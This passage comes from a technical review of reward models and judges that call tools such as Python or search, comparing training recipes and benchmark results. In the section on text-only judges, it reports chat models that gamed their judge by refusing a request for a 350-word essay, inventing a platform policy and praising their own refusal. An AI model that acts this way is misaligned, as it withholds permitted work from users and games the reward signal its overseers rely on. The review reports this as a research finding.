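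This may be because the supervised model still did not call a tool every time it needed one, even after 60,000 demonstrations. In one case, it checked a calculation in writing, got the numbers wrong and misjudged the step, while the final model ran a short program and judged it correctly. Zou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved the rate of tool use by 26.3% across 500 sampled outputs. The way they made the demonstrations may have contributed to the problem. The text before each inserted call came from a model that was about to do the calculation itself, and Qwen3-8B could easily continue by calculating in writing too.

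These tests also show little about how TaTToo would do on unfamiliar kinds of tables, because they are similar to its training data. One of the four source datasets comes from the same project as TableBench.

### One table step, from claim to verdict

*Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (Tang, Zhou and Mesgar, 2025) independently applied GenPRM's recipe to tables. The problems came from WTQ, which contains questions about Wikipedia tables, and TabFact, which contains claims to check against them. Sampling supplied the step labels, QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs, and the consensus filter again removed disagreements.

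One of their examples uses a table of 22 opinion polls from Cyprus's 2013 presidential election. The question is whether the candidate Anastasiades led by more in the poll of February 1, 2013 or that of December 3, 2012. The second step of a solution states his share in each. A check of the December figure could look like this, where the claim and the table are real and the rest is illustrative:

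| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In the poll of December 3, 2012, Anastasiades had 35.6%. | Solution |
| Analysis | This figure should match one cell, in the row for that date. | Reward model |
| Program | `row = [r for r in table if r[2] == "3 December 2012"][0]` and then `print(row[0], row[3])` | Reward model |
| Observation | `Prime Consulting Ltd 35%` | Python interpreter |
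| Rationale | The table gives 35%, so the claimed 35.6% is wrong. | Reward model |
| Verdict | No | Reward model |

The program finds the row by its date and prints only the pollster and the share. A program that picked the row by its position could have confirmed the mistake. The December 3 poll is the twelfth in the table. If the header is row 0, the right call is `table[12]`, but a model that counts the first poll as row 0 will write `table[11]`, which returns the December 2 poll, where Anastasiades had exactly 35.6%.

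### When code helps and when it hurts

Tang and colleagues labeled 1,916 solution steps by hand to measure the reward models' accuracy. With code, the 7-billion-parameter version judged about 91% of WTQ steps and 90% of TabFact steps correctly. From its written analysis alone, it judged 81% and 80% correctly. Calling every step correct would have scored 71% over the whole sample, so the text-only scores are only a modest improvement. Code raised accuracy by about ten points, far more than it did in mathematics, although the two studies use different measures. It also roughly doubled the running time.

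The researchers then examined 60 randomly chosen steps on which the versions with and without code disagreed. The version with code was right on 43 of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate at which it is right in such disagreements could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. Code helped with counting, calculating totals, comparing values against a threshold and fetching particular cells.

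Two faults recurred among the failures, though Tang and colleagues don't count them separately. In some cases the model confused row numbers that count the header with row numbers that don't, as in the `table[11]` example. In others the program printed much or all of the table when the claim concerned only a few cells. The model then had to find the right cell in a long observation, the job it had called the tool to do. Neither fault produces an error message, so a filter for failed programs would miss both.

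### Outside the training domain

A reward model that judges steps better isn't always better at choosing answers. Tang and colleagues had each reward model choose the solution with the highest average step score out of eight. Two of the test datasets, CRT and SciTab, were not used in training. CRT has unusually complex questions about Wikipedia tables, and SciTab has claims from scientific papers.

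| Selection method | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.9% | 88.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% |
| Text-only, 7 billion parameters | 62.9% | 88.4% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| With code, 7 billion parameters | 66.1% | 90.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| With code, 32 billion parameters | 68.9% | 92.4% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Perfect selection | 82.5% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 88.4% |

On the familiar datasets, both versions with code beat a majority vote. On the new ones, the smaller version did worse than the vote and the larger one roughly matched it. But code improved the smaller model's step judgments on the new datasets too, by 6 points on CRT and 10 on SciTab. Much of the problem therefore seems to arise when the step scores are used to choose an answer.

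Steps in a table problem depend less on each other than steps in mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes all the later ones wrong. In the Cyprus example, four of the five steps contain errors, but the final answer, February, is right (the correct margins are 18.6 points in February and 15.9 in December). A perfect step checker would give this solution an average score of 0.2. Another solution correctly counts the drivers in each of six racing teams and lists five teams with at least three drivers, but gives the total as 4. Seven of its eight steps are correct, so it would average 0.875 despite its wrong answer. Correct steps followed wrong ones in 14% of a hand-labeled sample of solutions from WTQ, 19% from TabFact, 37% from CRT and 50% from SciTab.

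Loose connections also interfere with the consensus filter. After the false 35.6%, many sampled continuations would still pick the right poll, so the estimated label could be "correct" while QwQ-32B rightly marks the step as wrong, and the filter would then discard the solution. Tang and colleagues checked 50 solutions from before filtering and 50 from after, and the share of wrong steps fell from 15.8% to 5.6%. They take this as a sign of clean data, but if these are mistakes in the solutions themselves, as their description suggests, the filter removed most of the errors the reward model was supposed to learn to recognize.

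Without retraining, giving more weight to the last steps of a solution raised the larger model's accuracy by 4.6 points on CRT and 2.7 on SciTab, enough to beat a majority vote on both.

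## How the quality of the examples limits the trained model

A student model can fail to learn a behavior even from a large set of examples, as TaTToo's missed tool calls illustrate. Each trace demonstrates several decisions: whether to call a tool, which one, with what arguments, and, after each result, whether to call again or give a verdict. The examples may omit situations that the student will meet. They also record choices that suited the model that wrote them, which usually has different abilities.

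### Learning when to call

Supervised fine-tuning treats the decision to call a tool like any other prediction. Suppose that for prompts of a certain kind, a share c of the example traces call a tool and the rest go straight to a verdict. If the model gives a call the probability p, its average loss on that decision is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = c. The model learns how often the teacher called a tool on such prompts, whether or not the calls helped. If every example contains a call, c is 1 and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so nothing in the training discourages needless calls such as Themis's empty search in the fight-or-flight trace.

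The remedy is to add examples without tool calls, on prompts the model can tell apart from those whose examples contain calls. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026), which trains agents to use tools to carry out requests, includes some requests that need only a written reply. During reinforcement learning, a response to these requests counts as correct only if it contains no valid call.

The same is true of the decision to stop calling tools. TARA's filter limits its examples to three steps, so a third observation is always followed by a rationale rather than a fourth call.

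Choosing the right tool gets harder when the examples for different tools look alike. Themis ranked 76% of the Google Search pairs correctly when trained on that task alone, but 65% when trained on all of TARA, a drop of 15 pairs out of 134. The plain reward model based on Vicuna-7B improved from 65% to 72% with the same change, so the extra data wasn't harmful in itself. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of sources, especially Reddit, which they say made the tasks overlap. Confusion between Google Search and WikiSearch would fit that explanation, but they don't report which tool Themis called for these pairs.

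### How Themis's calls changed during training

Li and colleagues also counted Themis's tool calls during training. The total rose and then fell, while the number of wrong calls gradually declined. They conclude that Themis learned to use its tools effectively. The counts do suggest that it made fewer mistakes, but the reference line in their chart is the number of calls in TARA, where every example includes a tool call. Matching that line means calling tools as often as the examples do.

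Themis called Google Search more than any other tool, which Li and colleagues compare to people's habit of turning to a search engine. A simpler explanation is that the two search tasks supply most of the training data, but this is incomplete because WikiSearch has more training items than Google Search. Perhaps the Google Search traces contain more calls each, or Themis also used Google on questions from other tasks.

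In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained Themis on TARA plus 50,000 chat pairs without tool calls from HH-RLHF, nearly four times the number of training items in TARA. The added pairs might have taught Themis when to skip a call. The paper reports how accurately the model ranked answers, but not how often it called a tool on chat that needed no check, so it's unclear whether the pairs improved its decisions about when to call.

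### Rules that remove useful examples

In TIR-Judge, the judge that learns to run Python, some of the gaps come from deliberate rules. Xu and colleagues score each trace with

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1]).

R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_t is 1 if the trace contains at most three tool calls and all its code runs without errors. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. A correct verdict that breaks any of these rules gets a total reward of 0.1. According to the formula, only traces with the full reward of 1 become examples for imitation.

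Suppose a judge forgets a closing bracket in the code that counts the words of the eucalyptus poem. Python returns a syntax error, and the judge fixes the bracket, counts 321 words and correctly fails the poem. This trace would be good for teaching a model to recover from mistakes, but it earns only 0.1, so it never becomes a training example.

Reinforcement learning doesn't teach error repair well either. TIR-Judge writes eight traces for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If five traces earn 1, one with a repaired error earns 0.1 and two wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.64, so training makes the repaired trace less likely. The judge learns to avoid errors but learns little about fixing them. By contrast, *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which covers agents that process images through code, deliberately includes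 error handling and sequences of several tools in its starting examples.

TIR-Judge has another rule for prompts about safety and general helpfulness, which supply 5,000 of its 26,361 training items. On these, R_f is 1 only if the judge calls no tool. The rule discourages needless calls, but it applies to every prompt in these categories, even when a check would help. If the eucalyptus prompt were in the helpfulness set, a judge that counted with code and was right 95% of the time would earn 0.095 on average. Training would push it toward guessing from reading, which would earn 0.60 on average if it was right 60% of the time.

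Xu and colleagues found that a judge trained by reinforcement learning on only chat or only reasoning prompts transferred poorly to other tasks, and that a mixture of prompts with and without tools worked better.

### A teacher's traces or the model's own

Xu and colleagues trained two versions of TIR-Judge that differ in where their examples come from. They started each version from the same two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

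TIR-Judge-Distill imitates Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model from Google with access to code execution. The researchers collected about 10,000 of its traces, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They fine-tuned the student on these traces for one pass, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

TIR-Judge-Zero uses no teacher model. The researchers first apply reinforcement learning to the original model, then have the resulting model write four traces for each prompt. They discard traces with a wrong verdict, a format error or a code error, and keep at most one per prompt, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. They fine-tune the original model on these traces and apply reinforcement learning again. They run this cycle twice. Because each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original weights, what the model learned through reinforcement learning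 in one round carries over to the next only through the examples.

Preferring fewer calls makes the judge faster, but it can also favor guesses. Suppose the model guesses without making a call in 20% of its traces and is right 60% of the time, while in the rest it makes one call and is right 95% of the time. For 40% of prompts, at least one of the four traces will be a correct guess. Always picking the correct trace with the fewest calls therefore raises the share of guesses from 20% of the traces the model writes to 40% of those it imitates. The next round of reinforcement learning can correct this only if making calls raises the reward enough.

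The teacher, Gemini, has the opposite habit and tends to call the tool too often. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 90.1% when it could run code. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a cap on the number of calls, which Gemini sometimes reaches before finishing its judgment. The filter removes these unfinished traces because they have no verdict, but the traces that pass still come from a model with this habit.

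### Results of the two recipes

The main test, PPE Correctness, consists of pairs in which one answer is verifiably right. It draws on five datasets. These are the accuracies, in percent, when each judge chooses between two answers, with IFBench as a second test of instruction following:

| Test | Distill, 4B | Zero, 4B | Distill, 8B | Zero, 8B | Teacher with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, average | 71.3 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
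| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 69.0 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 73.1 |
| MATH | 88.7 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 54.8 | 61.7 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| MBPP-Plus (programs) | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.6 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 73.7 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

Zero has the higher PPE average at both sizes, by 5.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger. Before training, the smaller model averaged 60.8% and the larger 65.7% with the same tool, so both recipes greatly improved the models.

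Distill did better than Zero on instruction following. It led on IFBench at both model sizes and on IFEval at 8 billion parameters (8B). The gap was wider on RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several answers. The 8B Distill got 58.1% of the instruction-following items right, compared with 45.6% for Zero, but Zero led by a similar margin in mathematics, 84.1% to 72.7%. When the judges scored one answer at a time, Distill also had a slightly higher PPE average at 8B, 71.0% to 70.3%, although Zero still led at 4B.

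In that last setting, both larger judges beat the teacher, which scored 67.1%. Although the teacher's limits affect what the examples contain, Distill can outperform its teacher because it imitates only traces with correct verdicts and then continues with reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues recommend Distill where the teacher is clearly stronger than the student, such as in instruction following, but the programming results don't fit that advice. On IFEval, the teacher led the untrained 8-billion-parameter model by 23 points, and Distill closed the whole gap. On MBPP-Plus, the teacher led by 31 points, but Distill closed less than a third of the gap, while Zero closed almost half without a teacher. One likely reason is that a small model can easily copy the line of code needed to check a word count. Finding the bug in a program takes well-chosen test cases, and a few thousand examples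 may not teach a small model to come up with them.

Distill also made more syntax errors than Zero at 8B, with a rate of 3.65% compared with 1.20%. The untrained model's rate was 4.95%. Gemini's programs may be harder for a small model to reproduce than programs it wrote itself. The errors probably explain only part of the accuracy gap. If the rates are per judgment, and each extra error turns an otherwise correct verdict into a 50/50 guess, the extra errors account for about 1.2 points of the 2.7-point gap on PPE.

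### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the examples

Both versions received reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how well a judge does after imitation alone. Zero had 23.0 hours of reinforcement learning and Distill had 8.5, on the same eight processors, so Zero's lead on PPE may come partly from the additional training. Zero's entire training took 29 hours and cost about $690, while Distill's took 11 hours and cost about $340, including $130 for the teacher.

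The selection rules also differ, and only Zero's favors short traces with few calls. That preference might have made Zero worse at checking whether instructions were followed, where the verdict often depends on a single count, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this. A cleaner experiment would train both versions with reinforcement learning for the same number of hours and choose among Gemini's traces by the rule used for Zero.

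The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because Zero imitates its own filtered traces between rounds. To measure the effect of that step alone, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on its own filtered traces without reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved only modestly, whereas reinforcement learning brought substantial gains. They don't report the same test with Gemini's traces, which would show what a judge learns from imitating a stronger teacher alone.

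### The case against relying on imitation

During imitation, the model always continues from the teacher's tokens, but when it judges alone, it continues from its own. If it does something the teacher would not have done, it reaches a situation that no example covers. If the chance of this is 3% at each decision, 46% of traces with 20 decisions will include at least one such departure. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by training the model on the situations that its own decisions lead to.

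This argument is strongest for long tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which trains an agent for tasks with many steps, notes that the harm from a wrong early call may appear only many turns later. Under the same assumption, a judge that makes three decisions has a 9% chance of departing from the examples, so imitation should work better for the judge than for such an agent.

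More examples may not help once the model has learned what they can teach. *Agent-R²* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent on a teacher's traces and tested it on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The untrained model succeeded on 32.4% of the tasks. Imitating about 3,000 traces raised this to 45.3%, but a further 1,000 added only 0.2 points. Using the additional 1,000 tasks for reinforcement learning instead raised the rate to 51.0%. The agent does office work and doesn't judge answers, but unlike TIR-Judge's experiment, this one separates the effect of more data from the effect of reinforcement learning.

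### Why small models may need examples first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows sometimes. If 1% of a model's traces contain a working call, a group of eight traces will contain at least one only 8% of the time. If 20% do, the chance is 83%. A short round of imitation can raise the rate from 1% to 20%. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which trains an agent to use chemistry tools, starts with examples because the agent is slow to learn the format of a call through reinforcement learning alone.

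Judges are also harder to train to use tools because they can get rewards without them. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, and reinforcement learning may improve its written reasoning while it stops calling tools. In *ImagineAgent*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw tool calls decline when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that interprets images. They then did supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

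Other agents differ in how much they benefit from training on examples before reinforcement learning. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, which did badly on the paper's terminal and programming tasks, couldn't benefit from reinforcement learning without this training. Moderate fine-tuning gave the best starting point. But for the search agents in *Evaluate-as-Action* (2026), standard reinforcement learning reached an average of 33.1% from the original model and 33.5% after fine-tuning on examples. The examples mainly reduced malformed calls and made early training more stable.

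The difference may come from what each model could do before training. TIR-Judge-Zero could begin without a teacher because Qwen3-8B already followed the required format, with errors in less than 1% of cases. Qwen3-8B still gained little from having the tool, so it had to learn when to write a check and how to use the result. A model that can't yet produce a valid call has more to gain from examples.

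### Text-only judges and their teacher's reasoning

The strongest evidence that a reward model needs a teacher's reasoning comes from judges that don't use tools. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before reinforcement learning, while others trained with reinforcement learning using only its scores.

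Imitation raised the larger judge's agreement with the standard from 86.0 to 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement, but the smaller judge's only from 85.1 to 85.9. Imitation made a much greater difference when the judges were used to train chat models. Chat models trained with judges that had not been trained on the teacher's reasoning earned rising rewards but got low scores from gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with judges that had imitated the reasoning scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning was essential.

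However, the chat models earned those high scores by cheating. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, one chat model refused, invented a platform policy against writing such text, and added a note praising its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b approved such answers even after the researchers changed its instructions to target the trick. Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had made the small judge match its teacher more closely, including its weaknesses, so answers that fooled one also fooled the other.

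Examples with the same decisions but less reasoning also produced worse judges. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge with high, medium and low effort. For medium and low effort, they kept only the cases where the decision matched the one made with high effort. Judges based on Qwen3-8B and trained on the high-, medium- and low-effort examples wrote an average of 982, 200 and 43 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement scores were 89.3, 86.0 and 79.9.

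### When the teacher is often wrong

In that study, the teacher's answers also counted as the correct ones, so a model that copied the teacher perfectly would get a perfect score. The study's second training stage, reinforcement learning, mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%. In most preference data the labels don't come from the teacher, so a weak teacher limits imitation much more.

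*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CSEG-RM, a reward model that reads an agent's answer and the documents the agent retrieved, but calls no tools. It checks in order whether the answer cites sources, whether the sources are independent, and how the answer handles conflicts between them. A full judgment can take six verdicts, and a mistake in one can make the final label wrong.

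The teacher, Qwen3-32B, gave the right final label for only 52.3% of the test items. The researchers kept those of its traces that had correct verdicts and complete output, about 14,900 in all, and compared three ways to train the student:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| Imitation only | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 73.5% | 76.7% |
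| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 83.3% |

Imitation brought the students slightly above their teacher. Reinforcement learning alone improved them much more, but the students that imitated the teacher before reinforcement learning did best. Even examples from a mediocre teacher therefore gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. Unlike the two versions of TIR-Judge, the models in the last two rows received the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning, though the combined version had more training overall because it also had an imitation stage.

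The combined version also worked better as the reward for training a search agent. With the 4-billion-parameter combined version, the share of the agent's answers with one of the three highest labels rose from 19% to 40%. With a reward model trained only with reinforcement learning, the final share was about ten percentage points lower.

### Examples with too few calls

Neither of these studies concerns a reward model that calls tools, so they can't show which tool-use examples make a good starting point for training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *ASTER*, but with models that solve mathematics problems in Python. They fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples, then applied reinforcement learning.

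Training on two existing datasets, whose traces mostly contain one or two calls, worked no better than starting without examples. One of them, ReTool, consists of written solutions whose calculations were rewritten as code. A model trained on it called tools more often at first, then went back to making few calls and stopped improving. ReTool's calls, like TaTToo's, appear in text written by a model that was reasoning without tools, so the student model may not learn that calling tools is useful.

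Zhang and colleagues then split their own 45,000 traces by the number of calls. Training on the 4,000 traces with at least nine calls gave the best result after reinforcement learning, ahead of the full set. The 37,000 with at most five calls came next, and the 22,000 with at most one came last. During reinforcement learning, each model's tool use stayed close to that in its examples. The number of calls may not be the only cause, since traces with many calls probably come from harder problems and contain more reasoning.

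Accuracy directly after imitation was a poor guide to the final result. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 72.7% without tools. Imitating the traces with many calls lowered this to 54.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.0%. A developer who compared sets of examples by accuracy before reinforcement learning could have rejected the best set.

These examples contained no failed calls, because Zhang and colleagues kept only traces in which every call ran. When GPT-5 graded the models' traces, it still rated error handling higher for models that started from these examples than for models that started differently. The models could practice repairing failed calls during reinforcement learning, which allowed up to 50 calls per problem and based the reward only on the final answer. TIR-Judge allows three calls, and its judges lose most of the reward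 after an error, so they get much less of that practice.

Examples with many calls don't necessarily help a judge. Zhang and colleagues also trained two solvers from the same examples, allowing one 10 calls per problem during reinforcement learning and the other 50. With 256 calls available at test time, the 50-call solver scored 83.0% and the 10-call solver 77.7%. With only two available, the 50-call solver scored 32.3% and the 10-call solver 51.5%. A judge that can make only three calls probably needs examples that reach a sound verdict within three. Otherwise it may run out of calls before it finishes, as Gemini sometimes did.

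## Where tools improve on reward models without them

Writing, filtering and imitating traces is worth the effort only if the resulting reward model judges better than one without tools. Li and colleagues first measured this in 2023 by comparing Themis with a reward model without tools, both built on Vicuna-7B.

### Themis on TARA, tool by tool

The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly after training on all of TARA's tasks together.

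| Task | Test pairs | Plain model | Themis | Gain in points | Gain in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 300 | 33.67 | 90.91 | +57.2 | +172 |
| Multi-Tools | 144 | 81.25 | 99.31 | +18.1 | +26 |
| Weather | 158 | 83.54 | 100.00 | +16.5 | +26 |
| Calendar | 106 | 83.96 | 100.00 | +16.0 | +17 |
| Code | 189 | 88.36 | 99.47 | +11.1 | +21 |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.16 | 98.05 | +3.9 | +6 |
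| WikiSearch | 284 | 92.61 | 93.31 | +0.7 | +2 |
| Google Search | 134 | 72.39 | 64.92 | −7.5 | −10 |
| All pairs | 1,469 | 75.63 | 93.31 | +17.7 | +260 |

The average counts every pair once, so the gain of 17.7 points means Themis ranked 260 more pairs correctly. This count uses 106 Calendar pairs, the number that fits the stated total. Translator accounts for 172 of the 260, about two thirds. Excluding Translator, the gain is 7.5 points.

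Most of the remaining gain comes from tasks in which the tool also supplied the label. Calendar, Weather and Multi-Tools add 69 correctly ranked pairs. Code adds 21, and the wrong programs in its pairs are those that fail the dataset's tests. On Calculator, WikiSearch and Google Search together, the plain model ranked 505 of 572 pairs correctly and Themis ranked 503.

That tie is only weak evidence that calculators and search engines don't help. The plain model was already right on 94% of Calculator pairs and 93% of WikiSearch pairs, perhaps because GPT-4's wrong answers were easy to spot, so Themis had little room to improve. Themis lost by only ten pairs on Google Search, which could be chance, and it led by 11 points when both models were trained on Google Search alone. Still, Themis had no overall advantage on these three tasks, which are the closest in TARA to questions people really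 ask.

The gain also depends on how thoroughly the model learns from the traces. Li and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter Themis with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. It averaged 82.57%, still ahead of the plain model, but only because of the Translator task. On the other seven tasks, it ranked 993 of 1,169 pairs correctly, 17 fewer than the plain model. A fully trained Themis with 33 billion parameters had the best average, 95.21%, but the comparison includes no plain model of that size.

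### A baseline worse than guessing

The plain model ranked only 101 of the 300 Translator pairs correctly, or 33.67%. Random guessing would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time, so bad luck can't explain a score this low. The plain model based on BERT-Large did even worse, at 22.67%.

A misleading cue could produce such a score. For example, if right answers tend to be longer in most of TARA but shorter in Translator, a model that learned to prefer long answers would often pick the wrong one in Translator. But the plain Vicuna-7B did just as badly, at 34.33%, when trained on Translator pairs alone. The cue would then have to be reversed between Translator's training and test pairs, although both came from the same process.

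Ties are another possible explanation. The plain models read at most 512 tokens. The questions come from MLQA, a dataset of questions about passages, and text in languages such as Hindi and Arabic breaks into many tokens. If a passage used up all 512 tokens before the answer began, the model would give both answers the same score, and a program that checks whether the right answer scored higher would count the tie as a mistake. A model that tied on a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 33%. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't specify whether the items include the passages or how they counted ties.

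Whatever the cause, 33.67% doesn't measure how well a reward model can judge foreign-language answers without a tool. Against a baseline of 50%, Translator's gain would be 41 points and the overall gain 14.3. A fairer comparison would use a plain model with much more multilingual training, which might not need a translator. Few later systems have followed Themis in using one. You et al. examined the tools of 34 tool-augmented judges and found that code execution and search are the most common, while translation is uncommon.

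### Themis outside TARA

Li and colleagues also compared the two models on data from other sources. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | Size | Plain model | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF chat, after training on TARA only | 150 pairs | 35.78 | 55.00 |
| The same, after further training on 500 chat pairs | 150 pairs | 65.83 | 70.00 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that people often get wrong | 817 questions | 30.7 | 36.8 |
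| Chinese trick questions in English translation | Not given | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| WebGPT comparisons, with such pairs in training | 2,400 pairs | 66.68 | 69.53 |
| HH-RLHF chat, with 50,000 such pairs in training | Not given | 72.34 | 77.59 |

The 19-point lead in the top row is much less impressive than it looks, because it comes mainly from the plain model again scoring below chance. Themis's 55% is compatible with guessing, since the test seems to have had only 120 pairs. A score of 55.00% would be 82.5 pairs out of 150, which is impossible, but it is exactly 66 out of 120, and 120 also fits most of the other scores in this test. After further training on chat, Themis led by about five pairs.

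TruthfulQA provides better evidence. The reward model scores every answer option for each question and picks the highest. For a question about what CERN, the European physics laboratory, did in 2012, Themis searched Google, found that CERN had discovered the Higgs boson, and gave that option 6.96. It gave the option that CERN ended the world −25.03. Over the whole test, Themis answered about 50 more questions correctly than the plain model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But live search may give Themis an unfair advantage, because it can return pages that discuss these well-known questions.

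TARA's Google Search task also draws on the WebGPT comparisons. Themis scored 7.5 points lower than a reward model without tools on that task's 134 pairs, but 2.9 points higher on 2,400 pairs. The larger test is more reliable, and it suggests that search makes a reward model slightly better at judging long answers to everyday questions.

The five-point gain in the last row is harder to credit to tools. The added chat pairs contained no tool calls, and search results seldom show which of two replies is more helpful. Themis was also trained to predict text, unlike the plain model, and that training alone may have improved its scores. More chat data seems to have helped at least as much as tools. RAFT, a tool-free system from other researchers, reached 79.52% on the same dataset after supervised training on 112,000 good answers and reward training on 100,000 pairs.

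Li and colleagues then used each reward model to train a chat model by reinforcement learning on part of TARA. In one problem, a car has gone 1,728 miles and then uses two 20-gallon tanks of gas at 30 miles per gallon. The chat model trained with Themis gives the correct total of 2,928 miles, while the one trained with the plain reward model gives 2,128. On 200 prompts from four domains, people preferred the chat model trained with Themis in all four, though each domain had only 50 prompts if they were spread evenly. The paper gives the average result both as a win rate of 32% and as "+32%", so the figure could be the share of wins or the margin over losses.

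### Tools or written reasoning?

Themis calls tools and writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the plain model does neither, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Written reasoning can account for most of the improvement. In GenPRM, written analysis produced nearly all of the improvement in checking mathematics, and running the code afterward added 0.6 points.

The proper control is a text-only judge trained in the same way on the same data. Xu and colleagues made one by switching off code execution during TIR-Judge's reinforcement learning. The judge with Python was consistently more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, but slightly worse on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

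Misleading tool results probably don't explain the small loss on chat and safety prompts. In training, TIR-Judge earned its full reward on such prompts only when it made no tool call, so it learned to judge them by reading. Perhaps practice at writing checks left less training for judging tone and harm. A developer could avoid the loss by sending these prompts to a text-only judge.

This control shows that the tool helps beyond the reasoning that accompanies it, but only for a judge trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody has run an equally well-controlled test on a judge trained by imitation alone to evaluate general preference pairs.

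A comparison with larger judges gives an idea of which tasks benefit. RRM-32B and RM-R1-32B are text-only judges with four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge-Zero, the version that learned without a teacher. These are the percentages of pairs that each judged correctly:

| Test | TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B, with Python | RRM-32B | RM-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 80.8 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
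| IFBench (instructions) | 68.9 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
| MATH | 94.0 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 76.6 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 58.5 | 68.4 | 65.2 |
| MBPP-Plus (programs) | 68.8 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| JudgeBench (hard reasoning) | 72.0 | 76.0 | 78.4 |

TIR-Judge-Zero, the small judge with an interpreter, is far ahead on checkable instructions. On the other tests in the table, except IFBench, it is level with the larger judges or behind them. All three judges average between 75% and 76% on PPE Correctness, which combines five of these tests, but without IFEval, TIR-Judge-Zero would average 74.5% and the larger judges about 79%.

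Running a program exposes a bug only if the judge chooses inputs that trigger it, and a larger model is better at choosing them. On advanced science questions, an interpreter can do the arithmetic but can't supply a missing fact.

Training data may explain part of TIR-Judge's lead on instruction following. TIR-Judge trained on about 3,300 instruction-following items labeled by programs, while the larger judges trained on other mixtures. The control with code switched off is therefore stronger evidence that tools help than this table is, even though the table's gaps are larger.

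The same division appears on RewardBench 2. Claude Opus 4, a much larger model from 2025, scored lower than TIR-Judge-Zero on instruction following (41.9% to 45.6%) and mathematics (74.9% to 84.1%), but higher on factual accuracy (82.7% to 64.8%).

Xu and colleagues also measured how much judges improve results when they choose among candidate answers. For each of the 1,139 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, three language models each wrote several programs. A single program was correct 32% of the time. The program chosen by RRM-7B, a text-only judge, was correct 39% of the time, and the one chosen by the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero, which can run Python, was correct 43% of the time. On IFEval prompts, which test instruction following, the figures were 81%, 82% and 87%, so TIR-Judge-Zero removed about a third of the failures and RRM-7B removed very few.

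### Giving a tool to a model that has not practiced

Xu and colleagues tested whether access to a tool is enough, without example traces, by giving Python to models that had not been trained to use it for judging. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen3-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash at choosing between two answers.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Python | Gemini | Gemini with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
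| PPE Correctness, average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| IFEval | 58.4 | 60.8 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| MATH | 80.2 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| MBPP-Plus | 57.8 | 54.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| IFBench | 61.3 | 52.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 93.4 | 90.1 |

Qwen3-8B gained nothing on average from the interpreter. It improved in mathematics and slightly on IFEval, but lost almost nine points on IFBench. Many IFBench instructions can't be tested with simple code, and a model not trained to use tools may write a check for them anyway.

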